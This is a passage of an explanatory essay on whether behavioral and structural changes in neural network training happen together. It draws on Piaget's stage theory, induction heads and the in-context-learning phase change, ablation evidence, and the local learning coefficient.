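# Do behavioral and structural changes in neural network training happen together?

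## What it means for changes in training to coincide

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in thousands or millions of small steps to reduce the network's errors on example data. Much of this change is gradual, but researchers sometimes find a short stretch in which several things change at once: the errors fall faster, the network gains a new ability, and recognizable parts form inside it. Such a stretch can look like the boundary between two stages. The best-known case is a "phase change" that researchers at the AI company Anthropic described in 2022 in language models (programs that predict the next piece of a text). In a short window of training, the models abruptly became better at using the text they were given, and a kind of internal component called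 the induction head appeared.

A marker is a quantity that researchers track during training and whose change they take as a sign of a new stage. Behavioral markers come from the model's outputs, such as its error rate, and structural markers come from its internals, such as its weights. The lag between two markers is the training time between their changes. Concurrence is the requirement that the changes that supposedly define a stage happen at about the same time, so that the lags are small. Deciding how small they must be is harder than it looks. The requirement is older than the study of network training and comes from child psychology, where it has a poor record.

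### Piaget's stages and the conservation tasks

The psychologist Jean Piaget divided children's cognitive development into four stages. The third, concrete operations, begins at about age 6 or 7, when a child starts to reason systematically about objects and their properties. Piaget held that the abilities of a stage belong to a single logical structure, a *structure d'ensemble* ("structure of the whole"), which spreads quickly through the child's thinking once it exists. In *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, Fischer and Bullock (1984) give the example of a six-year-old girl who has just grasped that rearranging a group of objects does not change their number. If Piaget is right, her other ways of reasoning should turn into concrete operations soon afterwards, because the same structure underlies all the abilities of the stage.

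The conservation tasks test this by checking whether a child understands that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. In the number task, the experimenter lays out two equal rows of counters and spreads one of them out. A child who does not yet conserve answers that the longer row has more. In the substance task, the experimenter rolls one of two equal balls of clay into a sausage and asks whether both pieces still contain the same amount. In the weight task, the experimenter uses the same clay and asks whether the pieces still weigh the same, and in the volume task, whether they would displace the same amount of water. To an adult, all four are the same problem, because the experimenter has added nothing and taken nothing away.

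Children master the four versions of the task at different ages. Most fail the number task at 4 or 5 and master it between 6 and 8. The usual ages for the clay tasks are about 7 for substance, 9 for weight and 11 for volume, and Fischer and Bullock report the same order as a systematic sequence in the research. So a typical eight-year-old knows that the sausage has as much clay as the ball but still believes that the two differ in weight. Piaget called this horizontal décalage, from the French for a gap or shift, meaning that abilities psychologists attribute to one underlying structure appear at different times. Similarly, children can arrange sticks by length roughly three years before they can arrange blocks by weight.

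Such gaps are too common to treat as noise around a basically sound idea of stages. Fischer and Bullock write that the synchrony Piaget's model requires "has never been found", and they describe synchrony as low even among closely related abilities such as the conservation of number, clay and length. The prediction fails even if we allow that a child may need several separate acquisitions before the rapid transformation starts. They call unevenness the rule in development and, citing the psychologist John Flavell, add that performance changes with virtually every environmental factor researchers have manipulated. They report that Piaget said it was simply impossible to explain the cases in which the environment produced the unevenness.

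Some of the unevenness comes from the tests. When a toy bear messes up the row of counters instead of the experimenter, four-year-olds pass a task that they otherwise fail, probably because the repeated question no longer sounds like a hint that their first answer was wrong. The age at which an ability appears therefore depends partly on the test, and a gap between two such ages depends partly on both tests. Similarly, any lag between two markers in a network can depend partly on how each marker is measured.

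A weaker notion of stages survived in psychology. Fischer and Bullock reserve the word "levels" for periods of fast reorganization across many domains but not all, and count four between the ages of 4 and 18. They propose two signs of a level: a spurt on some continuous scale, and a temporary drop in the stability of behavior across a set of tasks. Flavell also left room for stages. He argued that a child's limited capacity for processing information may cap how uneven her abilities can be, and that thinking may be more uniform at the beginning and end of an acquisition than in the middle. He concluded that development might look more stage-like "if only we knew how and where to look". But if he is right about the middle, someone who tests only before and after the acquisition will find the child consistent both times and report a clean stage.

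Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, raised a different objection that bears more directly on neural networks. Piaget offered five criteria for the reality of his stages: invariant sequence, cognitive structure, integration, consolidation and equilibration. Brainerd granted that the stages describe behavior well enough, but doubted that they explain it. For stages to explain behavior, he argued, a theorist must name the behaviors that change, name the causes of the change, and provide a way to measure those causes separately from the behaviors. Without that separate measurement, the explanation is circular. If a mother asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb and is told that he is in the oral stage, she has learned only that he sucks his thumb. Brainerd's example of a theory that meets these requirements is George Coghill's account of movement in salamander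 embryos, in which each of five stages, from the first muscular contraction to swimming, is accompanied by neurological events that an anatomist can observe directly.

In this respect, networks are closer to Coghill's embryos than to Piaget's children, because researchers can inspect every weight at every moment of training. Psychologists never observed a *structure d'ensemble* directly. They inferred it from abilities that were supposed to appear together, so when the abilities appeared at different times, little evidence for it remained. In a network, researchers can date the structure and the behavior separately and measure the lag between them. They can also identify a specific mechanism and test Piaget's question of whether the skills that use it appear at the same time.

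### The balance scale, 1996

Long before large language models existed, psychologists used neural networks to study developmental stages in another of Piaget's tasks. A child sees a blocked balance scale with weights on pegs at various distances from the pivot, and predicts which side will fall when the block is removed. Schapiro and McClelland's *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* describes the four rules that Robert Siegler attributed to children in 1976. Under Rule I, a child compares only the number of weights. Under Rule II, she also considers distance, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule III, she always considers both but has no reliable method when they conflict. Rule IV, which only a minority of adolescents and adults reach, is the correct one, and consists of multiplying weight by distance on each side and comparing the results.

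To decide whether the passage from one rule to the next is a real jump or a fast slope, psychologists borrowed tests from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that change abruptly under smooth pressure. van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, work with its most popular model, the cusp. A behavior $Z$ depends on two control variables, $X$ and $Y$, and settles where the slope of a certain function is zero, which gives

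$$Z^3 - YZ - X = 0.$$

When $Y$ is negative, this equation has one solution for each $X$, and the behavior changes smoothly as $X$ grows. When $Y$ is positive, the equation has three solutions for $X$ in a certain range (where $27X^2 < 4Y^3$), and the middle one is unstable. The behavior then stays on the upper or lower branch, and it jumps from one to the other as $X$ moves smoothly out of the range. The signs of such jumps, called "catastrophe flags", include scores that cluster around two values with few in between, and a jump back that happens at a different value of $X$ from the jump forward (hysteresis).

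Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, ran these tests on a neural network. They replicated the simulations by James McClelland and a colleague in which a network of simple connected units learned to solve balance-scale problems, and found no signs of a stage transition in its performance. Since similar analyses of children's data had found such signs, they concluded that this type of network lacked something that children have. A second simulation, with a task in which the correct way of sorting stimuli changes partway through, supported this conclusion. The network's learning fitted the acquisition of links between stimulus and response, but not the acquisition of rules. They ended by speculating about whether other architectures might do better.

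Replying in 2009, Schapiro and McClelland added random variability to the network's processing and let it keep adapting to its own answers during the test. The extended network showed flags like those found in children, though everything inside it changed continuously. They also reexamined the children's data, which came from a 2001 experiment by Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas with 314 children aged 6 to 10. On the items that tested for hysteresis, 7 children showed it, 26 showed a sudden jump, and 11 showed the pattern expected from graded sensitivity to distance alone. Most children showed none of these. *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development* reported that networks trained with the cascade-correlation algorithm recovered some of the rules but apparently could not master torque. Raijmakers and Molenaar's *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory* (2004)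 used a different network design and showed that gradually changing the reach of the network's connections can qualitatively change how it represents what it has learned.

For modern models too, whether training appears to have stages depends on the architecture and on the test, and answers can seem to change abruptly while the underlying change is smooth. The 1996 study measured only the network's performance. Work on language models also examines their internals.

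### Loss, tokens and attention heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The training loss is the average over many positions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats, and one that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Each training step takes a batch of text, computes the loss and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The size of that move depends on the learning rate, which engineers usually vary on a schedule, raising it at the start of a run and lowering it later. The loss curve plots the loss against the number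 of steps or tokens processed.

Saving the model after each step would take an enormous amount of storage, so researchers save copies at chosen moments, called checkpoints, and compute most other markers from those afterwards.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Attention heads, several in each layer, are the parts that carry information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight on that key's position. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The head then copies information from these positions in proportion to their weights. Researchers can print the weights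 as a grid to see where a head attends.

An induction head completes repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains the token [A] followed by [B], goes on for a while, and reaches [A] again. In a novel, [A] might be the first name "Vera" and [B] the surname "Lindqvist". The simplest form of the mechanism takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and adds a trace of that token to the current vector. The vector at [B] now carries the information that [A] came before it.
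2. In a later layer, at the second [A], the induction head computes a query that matches positions whose preceding token was [A]. The key at [B] fits, so most of the attention weight goes there.
3. The induction head copies the identity of [B] to the current position, which raises the probability of [B] as the next token.

The two heads make a circuit, a set of model parts that jointly carry out one computation. The circuit does not depend on what [A] and [B] mean, so it works as well on gibberish as on a novel. The heads must work in sequence, but they can form at different times in training.

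### Two scores

The behavior that researchers connect with induction heads is in-context learning (ICL): the model improves its predictions from the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The usual behavioral marker for it compares the loss late in a text with the loss early in it. Writing $L_t$ for the average loss at the $t$-th token,

$$\text{ICL score} = L_{500} - L_{50}.$$

A more negative ICL score means the model gains more from context, which can be confusing. A model that uses context predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, so its loss is lower at the 500th and the score is negative. A hypothetical model with a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th has a score of −0.5, and is better at in-context learning than one with losses of 4.0 and 3.9, whose score is −0.1. On a graph, improvement in in-context learning looks like a fall. The score doesn't change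 if training lowers the loss equally at every position, even by a full nat.

The structural counterpart is the prefix-matching score. Researchers feed the model a string of $n$ random tokens followed by the same string again. For each position $i$ in the second copy, the same token occurred at position $i-n$, and the token that followed it sits at $i-n+1$. If $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that a head puts on position $j$ from position $i$, the score for that head is

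$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

The induction score runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect induction head would score 1. The test uses random tokens because grammar and stock phrases might otherwise lead a head to attend to the right token without performing induction. The score measures where a head attends but not what it does with the information, so a head could score well and hardly affect the output. Other structural markers do not concern particular heads. The local learning coefficient, for instance, measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the model's weights, with higher values indicating less degeneracy and a more complex model.

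### Why two markers might move together

Suppose that between two checkpoints a model's ICL score falls sharply and the prefix-matching scores of several heads jump. This could happen in at least four ways, and the most interesting is that the heads produced the model's in-context learning ability.

Two markers may change together because they partly measure the same thing. The training loss is an average over positions, and the ICL score is the difference between the losses at two of those positions. If the model suddenly improves only at late positions, both must change in the same step, so a lag of zero between them is not a discovery. Brainerd's thumb-sucker is another example of this overlap. Overlap can also fix the order of events. Brainerd pointed out that some of Piaget's sequences were inevitable because the later behavior consisted of the earlier one plus something more. Similarly,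 if a complete induction circuit is defined as a previous-token head plus an induction head, the previous-token head can never form after the complete circuit. To check for overlap, researchers can compute the two markers on different data, ask whether one could change without the other, and then look for a model in which it does. By this standard, the prefix-matching score on random tokens and the ICL score on natural text are fairly distinct. The prefix-matching score and the model's accuracy on repeated random tokens are less distinct, since the accuracy nearly measures the output side of what the prefix-matching score measures.

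If the markers are distinct, one change may have caused the other. Researchers commonly test this by ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of the model and seeing what breaks. If ablating certain attention heads in the finished model removes an ability, the ability depends on those heads at the end of training, but another mechanism may have produced it when it first appeared. Ablating the heads at each checkpoint through the transition is a better test, and intervening in training is better still. Researchers can keep the heads from forming and see whether the ability still appears on schedule, or install them early and see whether it appears sooner.

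The order of the changes also helps show whether one caused the other. If the ability improves before the heads show any sign of forming, the heads did not cause that improvement, at least if the structural marker is sensitive enough to detect the start of their formation. But a structure that forms well before the ability may still be one of its causes. A previous-token head contributes nothing to pattern completion until an induction head exists to use it, so it could be present for a long time without visibly affecting the ICL score. Concurrence is therefore neither required for a causal link nor enough to establish one.

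Both changes might also have a common cause, such as the learning rate reaching the end of its initial rise or the training data switching from one source to another. Van der Maas and Molenaar exclude such cases from their definition of a stage transition. They require the control variables to vary continuously, because a jump in behavior that merely follows a jump in the conditions doesn't involve reorganization from within. They cite a discussion of stages that did count outside causes, such as starting at a new school. In a network, outside causes are easy to rule out with extra training runs. Researchers can hold the learning rate constant, reshuffle the data, or move the suspected event by a fixed number of steps and see whether both markers move with it. These checks won't detect a common cause inside the network, such as a third component that both changes depend on. To detect that,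 researchers have to intervene on one marker and see whether the other still changes on time.

The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely changes can be timed. With one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, two changes that both fall between steps 5,000 and 6,000 look simultaneous but may be almost 1,000 steps apart, in either order. Two changes in neighboring intervals look separate but may be anywhere from a few steps to nearly 2,000 steps apart. Some projects save checkpoints at doubling intervals early in training. In that case, the later change may come at up to twice the step count of the earlier one if both fall in the same interval, and up to four times if they fall in neighboring intervals. It makes sense to repeat the run, or that part of it, with denser checkpoints before arguing about which marker came first.

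Even with denser checkpoints, it can be unclear when a change in training happened, because markers take time to change and somebody must decide which moment counts. Raijmakers and Molenaar recall a similar difficulty, Brainerd's objection that no one can tell a discontinuity in behavior from a continuous acceleration. If two markers are both halfway through their change at step 5,000, but one takes 400 steps to change and the other takes 2,000, the lag between their midpoints is zero. However, the slow marker starts changing 800 steps before the fast one, and the fast one finishes 800 steps before the slow one. A reported lag therefore means little without the rule used to date the changes and the spacing of the checkpoints.

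## Induction heads and the bump in the loss curve

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and argued that induction heads may be the mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. This Anthropic paper is the source of the term "phase change". Its argument starts from the observation that induction heads form in the same short window early in training as three other changes. The researchers then changed the architecture to see whether the window would move, removed heads to see what depended on them, and extrapolated from small models to large ones. They also describe individual heads that translate or match abstract patterns, as a sign that induction heads can do more than copy.

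The researchers trained each model once. Twelve of the models are small, with one to six layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Half of these have only attention layers, and the rest also have MLP layers, which process the vector at each position separately and are standard in working language models. The researchers trained another set of small models on internet books to see whether the data mattered. Six "full-scale" models range from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion weights. The few remaining models were trained for the experiment with a changed architecture.

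### Four changes in one window

Early in training, the ICL score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, was above −0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it fell to about −0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. At that score, the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. For the large models, the window covers perhaps the first 1 to 2 percent of training. The final score was about the same in a two-layer model and in the 13-billion-weight model, which surprised the researchers, since most things in machine learning improve gradually with training and with size.

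They had chosen positions 50 and 500 somewhat arbitrarily, so they also plotted how fast the loss falls as the position in the text increases. Before the window, the loss mostly stops improving around the 50th token, but after the window it keeps improving well past that token. Comparing other positions gave the same result.

The attention heads changed in the same window. The researchers fed each model 25 random tokens repeated four times and computed a prefix-matching score for each head. The scores of a few heads jumped from low to high. The researchers' definition of an induction head also requires it to copy the token it attends to. Heads that match prefixes usually copy too, but in models with more than 16 layers, a few lower the probability of the token they attend to, so using the prefix-matching score alone slightly overcounts induction heads.

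The change also shows up in the training loss. A loss curve normally flattens as training goes on, but in the window it briefly gets steeper before flattening again, which produces a small bump. Olsson and colleagues found no other place where this happens. Because the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, even an ability as striking as arithmetic would hardly be visible. A visible bump therefore suggests a change that affects predictions widely.

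Their fourth marker is the path that a model's predictions take during training. They chose one random position in each of 10,000 texts and recorded every checkpoint's loss at those positions. Each checkpoint is then a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and a training run traces a path through it. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the points spread out most, and keeping the first two gives a flat map of the paths. Models that make similar errors tend to lie near each other on this map. The paths turn sharply in the window.

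The one-layer models cannot form induction heads, because an induction head has to find a token by what came before it, and in an ordinary one-layer transformer the key at each position contains no information about the preceding token. These models also lack the jump in in-context learning, the bump and the turn. Olsson and colleagues consider this weak evidence on its own, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

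Counting four markers somewhat overstates the concurrence, because three of them come from the same measurements. The loss curve is the average of the 10,000 losses that go into the principal component analysis, and the ICL score compares losses at two positions in the same 10,000 texts. The turn in the path adds some information, since the loss could fall faster without any change in which tokens improve. But the more informative coincidence is between these three behavioral markers and the only structural marker, the prefix-matching scores.

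To see what the models had learned, Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* from before and after the window. Most of the changes involved repeated text. The models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which appears several times in the passage. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the models now predicted it again, as an induction head would. The researchers present the example as an anecdote, but I find the mistake more persuasive than shared timing, since few other mechanisms would make a model worse in just this way.

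### How precisely the checkpoints date the changes

Olsson and colleagues set the boundaries of the window by how fast the ICL score changes, then showed that the other changes fall inside it. They did not date each change separately or report lags between them, so they claim only that the changes happen within the same window, which is weaker than claiming they happen at the same step.

The researchers could have measured lags quite finely in the small models. They trained these models for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. In these runs the phase change took place at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, earlier than the 2.5 to 5 billion they give as the general window. About 40 checkpoints fall between 1 and 3 billion tokens. Two markers could have midpoints several hundred million tokens apart and still count as changing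 in the same window, but the checkpoints are close enough together to detect that lag.

The full-scale models have far fewer checkpoints, because the researchers saved them at doubling step counts. At $2^{11}$ steps, every one of these models had seen 2.15 billion tokens, which is about 1.05 million tokens per step. If the number of tokens per step stays constant, the neighboring checkpoints fall as follows:

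| Training step | Tokens seen | Position relative to the window of 2.5 to 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ = 1,024 | 1.07 billion | before |
| $2^{11}$ = 2,048 | 2.15 billion | before |
| $2^{12}$ = 4,096 | 4.29 billion | inside |
| $2^{13}$ = 8,192 | 8.59 billion | after |

The window contains only one checkpoint, so markers that changed at 2.2 billion and 4.2 billion tokens would look simultaneous. The two largest models may have no checkpoint in the window. Their number of tokens per step increased at some point after $2^{11}$ steps, and if it rose by more than a third right away, their next checkpoint came after 5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that co-occurrence is weaker evidence when there are only 15 points in time. For the full-scale models, the data show that the changes happened within the same few billion tokens, but not in what order.

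### What sets the date

Something outside the model, such as a scheduled change in the training settings, could also explain a shared window. Olsson and colleagues write that the window does not appear to correspond to any such change. In the small models, however, the learning rate rises over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so this warm-up ends within their window of 1 to 3 billion. The warm-up cannot produce the phase change by itself, because the one-layer models had the same warm-up and no bump, but it might influence when the phase change happens in models capable of one. An outside change did affect the loss later in the same runs. At step 4,750, well after the phase change, the researchers reduced the weight decay (a setting that continually shrinks the weights), and the loss curves of all the models bend slightly at that exact step.

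Olsson and colleagues point out in a footnote that all models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. So an unusually repetitive stretch of text could also, in principle, have set off the change in every model at once. This is less likely because the models trained on internet books went through the same phase change.

Later work suggests a simpler reason why models of such different sizes change at the same time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained transformers from scratch on a billion tokens of web text while varying the batch size $B$ (the number of texts per step) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens per text). They fitted a line with bends to each prefix-matching curve and took the first bend as the date at which induction heads emerge. The number of training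 tokens at that date followed

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 570{,}000,$$

with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed values. Model size had no significant effect between 50 million and 7 billion weights. When they repeated six of the configurations with two more random seeds, the dates barely moved.

Olsson and colleagues gave all their small and full-scale models the same context size, 8,192 tokens, and started them all with about the same number of tokens per step. If these settings largely determine when the change happens, the models should change at about the same point in training regardless of size. With 8,192 tokens per text and about 128 texts per step, however, the formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, which is earlier than either version of the window. I wouldn't read much into the gap, because the formula estimates the start of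 the rise rather than its middle, and the 2022 runs used other data and a long warm-up.

This weakens one of the main arguments for a causal link. Olsson and colleagues argue that two sharp transitions are very unlikely to coincide by chance across so many models. This reasoning requires the models to be independent trials. If shared settings determine when each change happens, a coincidence in one model will recur in all the others, and the 34 models provide much less evidence than 34 separate observations would.

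Aoyama and colleagues also found a small lag in a model with 125 million weights. The prefix-matching score rose abruptly, and the model's accuracy at completing repeated random text rose slightly later. But the average rank of the correct token among all 50,257 candidates improved at about the same time as the prefix-matching score. Accuracy rises only when the correct token reaches first place, so a climb from last place to second doesn't change it. Part of the lag between structure and behavior therefore came from the choice of behavioral measure.

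### Moving the change with smeared keys

To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues tried to move the phase change. They built a "smeared key" architecture in which a single attention layer can do the work of an induction circuit. For each head $h$, they added one trainable number $\alpha^h$ and replaced the key at position $j$ with a mixture of that position's key and the one before it:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h.$$

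The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is close to 1, the head behaves like an ordinary attention head. When it is close to 0, the key at each position describes the preceding token, so the head can do induction without a previous-token head.

If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper ones might go through it sooner. If induction heads are one of several important mechanisms, part of the gain in in-context learning should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier than the controls did. Olsson and colleagues write that larger models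 show the same shift, but they present results only for one and two layers.

This is stronger evidence than the original coincidence. The smeared-key models had the same size and training as their controls, including the warm-up, so neither the schedule nor the order of the data can explain why the change came earlier in the smeared-key models. At least for small models, the result also addresses the concern that the 34 models are not independent, because the heads and the ICL gain shifted together in time while the settings stayed fixed.

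But the modification gives every head access to the preceding token, so it could help any mechanism that relies on pairs of neighboring tokens, not just induction. The researchers conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. They add that larger models may have further mechanisms, and that the mechanism may change later in training.

### Removing heads from the small models

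Olsson and colleagues consider the ablations by far their strongest evidence. They removed one attention head at a time from the small models, at checkpoints throughout training, and measured how the ICL score changed. They ran more than 50,000 ablations in total.

For the main results, the researchers ran each model twice. In the first run they recorded where every head attended. In the second they set one head's output to zero and forced all the other heads to attend where they had before. In an induction circuit, a previous-token head helps mainly by influencing where the induction head attends. Fixing the attention preserves this effect even when the previous-token head is removed, so the method attributes pattern completion to the induction head. They also ran ordinary ablations, in which all later computations change in response to the missing head.

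In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning (ICL) came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The ablations cover the transition, so they show that the heads did not take over from an earlier mechanism. Removing most other heads appeared to increase ICL, as measured by the ICL score. The researchers suggest that damaging a model's ordinary predictions leaves more tokens that it can only predict from context. The score compares two losses, so it can improve when a model gets worse.

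Two results don't fit, and Olsson and colleagues list both as unexplained. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that is not an induction head develops in the second half of training, and removing it has an effect similar to undoing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one particular induction head changes the ICL score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

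They are also more cautious about models with MLP layers. In an attention-only model, the heads' contributions to the output nearly add up, so removing one head measures its share fairly well. MLP layers are not additive. Removing a head may disrupt the neurons that read its output, which makes the head look more important than it is. Or an MLP layer may need only one of two heads, so that removing either seems harmless. More recent results support this caution. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports the effect of removing the top induction head, or the MLP block in the same layer, on a synthetic copying task in eight small open models. The MLP block mattered about as much as the head or more. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, removing the head changed the score by 1.41 and removing the MLP block changed it by 2.16.

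Two outside researchers checked the basic mechanism at Anthropic's invitation. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reliably found induction circuits in two-layer attention-only transformers. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with a perfect version of the pattern recovered 99 percent of the loss increase that removing the head would cause. A simple approximation of the induction head's attention recovered about 65 percent, and a version that also matched two preceding tokens recovered about 75 percent. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. These checks support the description of the heads but don't show when they form.

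### What else could form in the window

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models. Larger models have more heads, and each head takes more compute to test, so the total compute grows faster than model size. For large models they instead rely on an analogy with smaller ones. All models with more than one layer show a sharp ICL gain of about the same size, with similar paths on the map and induction heads forming in the window. They doubt that the mechanism is different in large models, because none of their measurements shows where it changes.

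The alternative they find most compelling is that other heads form in the same window. Induction heads are one example of heads that build on the output of an earlier layer. The phase change may be when a model learns to combine layers at all, and induction heads may be just the easiest result to recognize. Large models have more heads and so more room for other combinations, which together might account for more of the ICL gain than induction heads do. In that case, all the markers would still move together.

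There is some evidence that other attention heads form around the same time as induction heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that name-mover heads emerge after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes. These heads copy the right name at the end of a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". Copy-suppression heads, which reduce the probability of certain repeated tokens, emerge on the same timescale. This range overlaps the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, but a fourfold range is too broad to show that the heads form together. Induction heads may also depend on components outside the simple circuit. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching" heads that guide induction heads to the right earlier token when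 a sequence has hidden structure. Removing them lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of other heads.

Another problem is that the ICL score can miss changes after the window. It stays near −0.4, but equal improvements at both positions leave it unchanged, and the loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training. Gaining 0.4 nats is probably harder when the loss is already low, so the model may need new mechanisms to keep the score where it was. Similarly, large models gain almost all of their advantage over small ones early in a text, mostly within the first ten tokens, where the ICL score cannot detect it. Olsson and colleagues say they don't know why the score stays so constant. They consider the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

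### Later tests in larger models

Since 2022, other researchers have run the ablations that were missing for large models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and the larger InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 percent with average outputs. In one task, Llama saw ten labeled examples and had to recognize whether four letters formed a repeating pattern. Ablating the top 1 percent of heads cut its accuracy from 91.3 percent to 59.7 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent. Ablating random heads in the same layers cut it only to 85.9 percent. Accuracy fell almost as far, to 65.3 percent, when they only blocked the top heads from attending to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one,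 so most of the drop came from losing the induction pattern.

In large models, several induction heads can do the same job. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing a single top induction head from LLaMA-3.1-8B barely affects pattern recognition, but removing more than three effectively disables it. Olsson and colleagues had warned that removing heads one at a time, as they did, can hide the importance of heads that duplicate each other.

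Neither of these tests used the ICL score. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used it in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, which studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt define. Because some heads score fairly high on both measures, they spared the strongest heads of one type when they ablated the other. In models with more than 345 million weights, ablating induction heads worsened the ICL score more than ablating function-vector heads, but the difference shrank as models grew. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, in which the prompt shows a few worked examples.

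Below 160 million weights, ablating either kind of head affected the ICL score no more than ablating random heads. This is hard to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' small models, where induction heads accounted for much of the score. The methods differed in that Yin and Steinhardt replaced the ablated heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, let the other heads' attention change, and excluded heads with both functions, which might be the most important ones in a small model. As far as I know, nobody has run both methods on the same small models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

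*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measures how removing attention heads affects the loss at different positions in the text, both in ordinary transformers and in models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. As the position increases, the effect of removing function-vector heads largely levels off, while the effect of removing induction heads keeps growing. An ICL score that compares the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th is therefore likely to reflect induction heads more than function-vector heads.

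All of these later tests removed heads from finished models. They suggest that induction heads still contribute to in-context learning in large models at the end of training, though the size of the contribution depends on how researchers measure it. They don't show whether the heads caused the jump when it happened. To find out, researchers would have to ablate heads in a large model at closely spaced checkpoints between about 1 and 5 billion tokens. The full-scale models of 2022 have at most a few checkpoints in that range.

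## The learning coefficient and the stages of a two-layer language model

Olsson and colleagues used the ICL score to define their window and then found other changes inside it. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at checkpoints throughout training, divided training into stages by the shape of the resulting curve, and then looked for matching changes in behavior and structure. The LLC's definition doesn't refer to attention heads or in-context learning, and researchers can compute it without knowing what a model is learning, so a match with the formation of induction heads would depend less on the choice of markers.

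### The exponent of a shrinking volume

A loss landscape assigns a loss to every possible setting of a model's weights. Starting from a trained model's weights, some changes raise the loss quickly, while others hardly affect it. The more room there is to change the weights without raising the loss, the more degenerate the landscape is at that point.

To define the LLC, take a local minimum $w^*$, meaning a setting of the weights that no nearby setting improves on. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks toward zero, so does the volume, approximately as

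$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. (The full formula can include a logarithmic factor, which does not change $\lambda$.)

With a single weight and the loss $w^2$, the loss stays within $\epsilon$ of its minimum as long as $w$ is between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The volume is the length of that interval, $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. With the loss $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. Halving $\epsilon$ leaves 71 percent of the interval in the quadratic case and 84 percent in the quartic case. The quartic loss constrains the weight less tightly, and a weight that does not affect the loss contributes nothing to the LLC.

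When a loss is a sum of separate terms like these, their contributions to the LLC add up. The loss $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. If all $d$ weights of a model were quadratic, the LLC would be $d/2$, so the LLC is somewhat like a count of the weights in effective use. It does not measure steepness, since the loss $10w^2$ confines $w$ to a shorter interval than $w^2$ does but has the same exponent, 1/2.

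### Estimating the LLC by sampling

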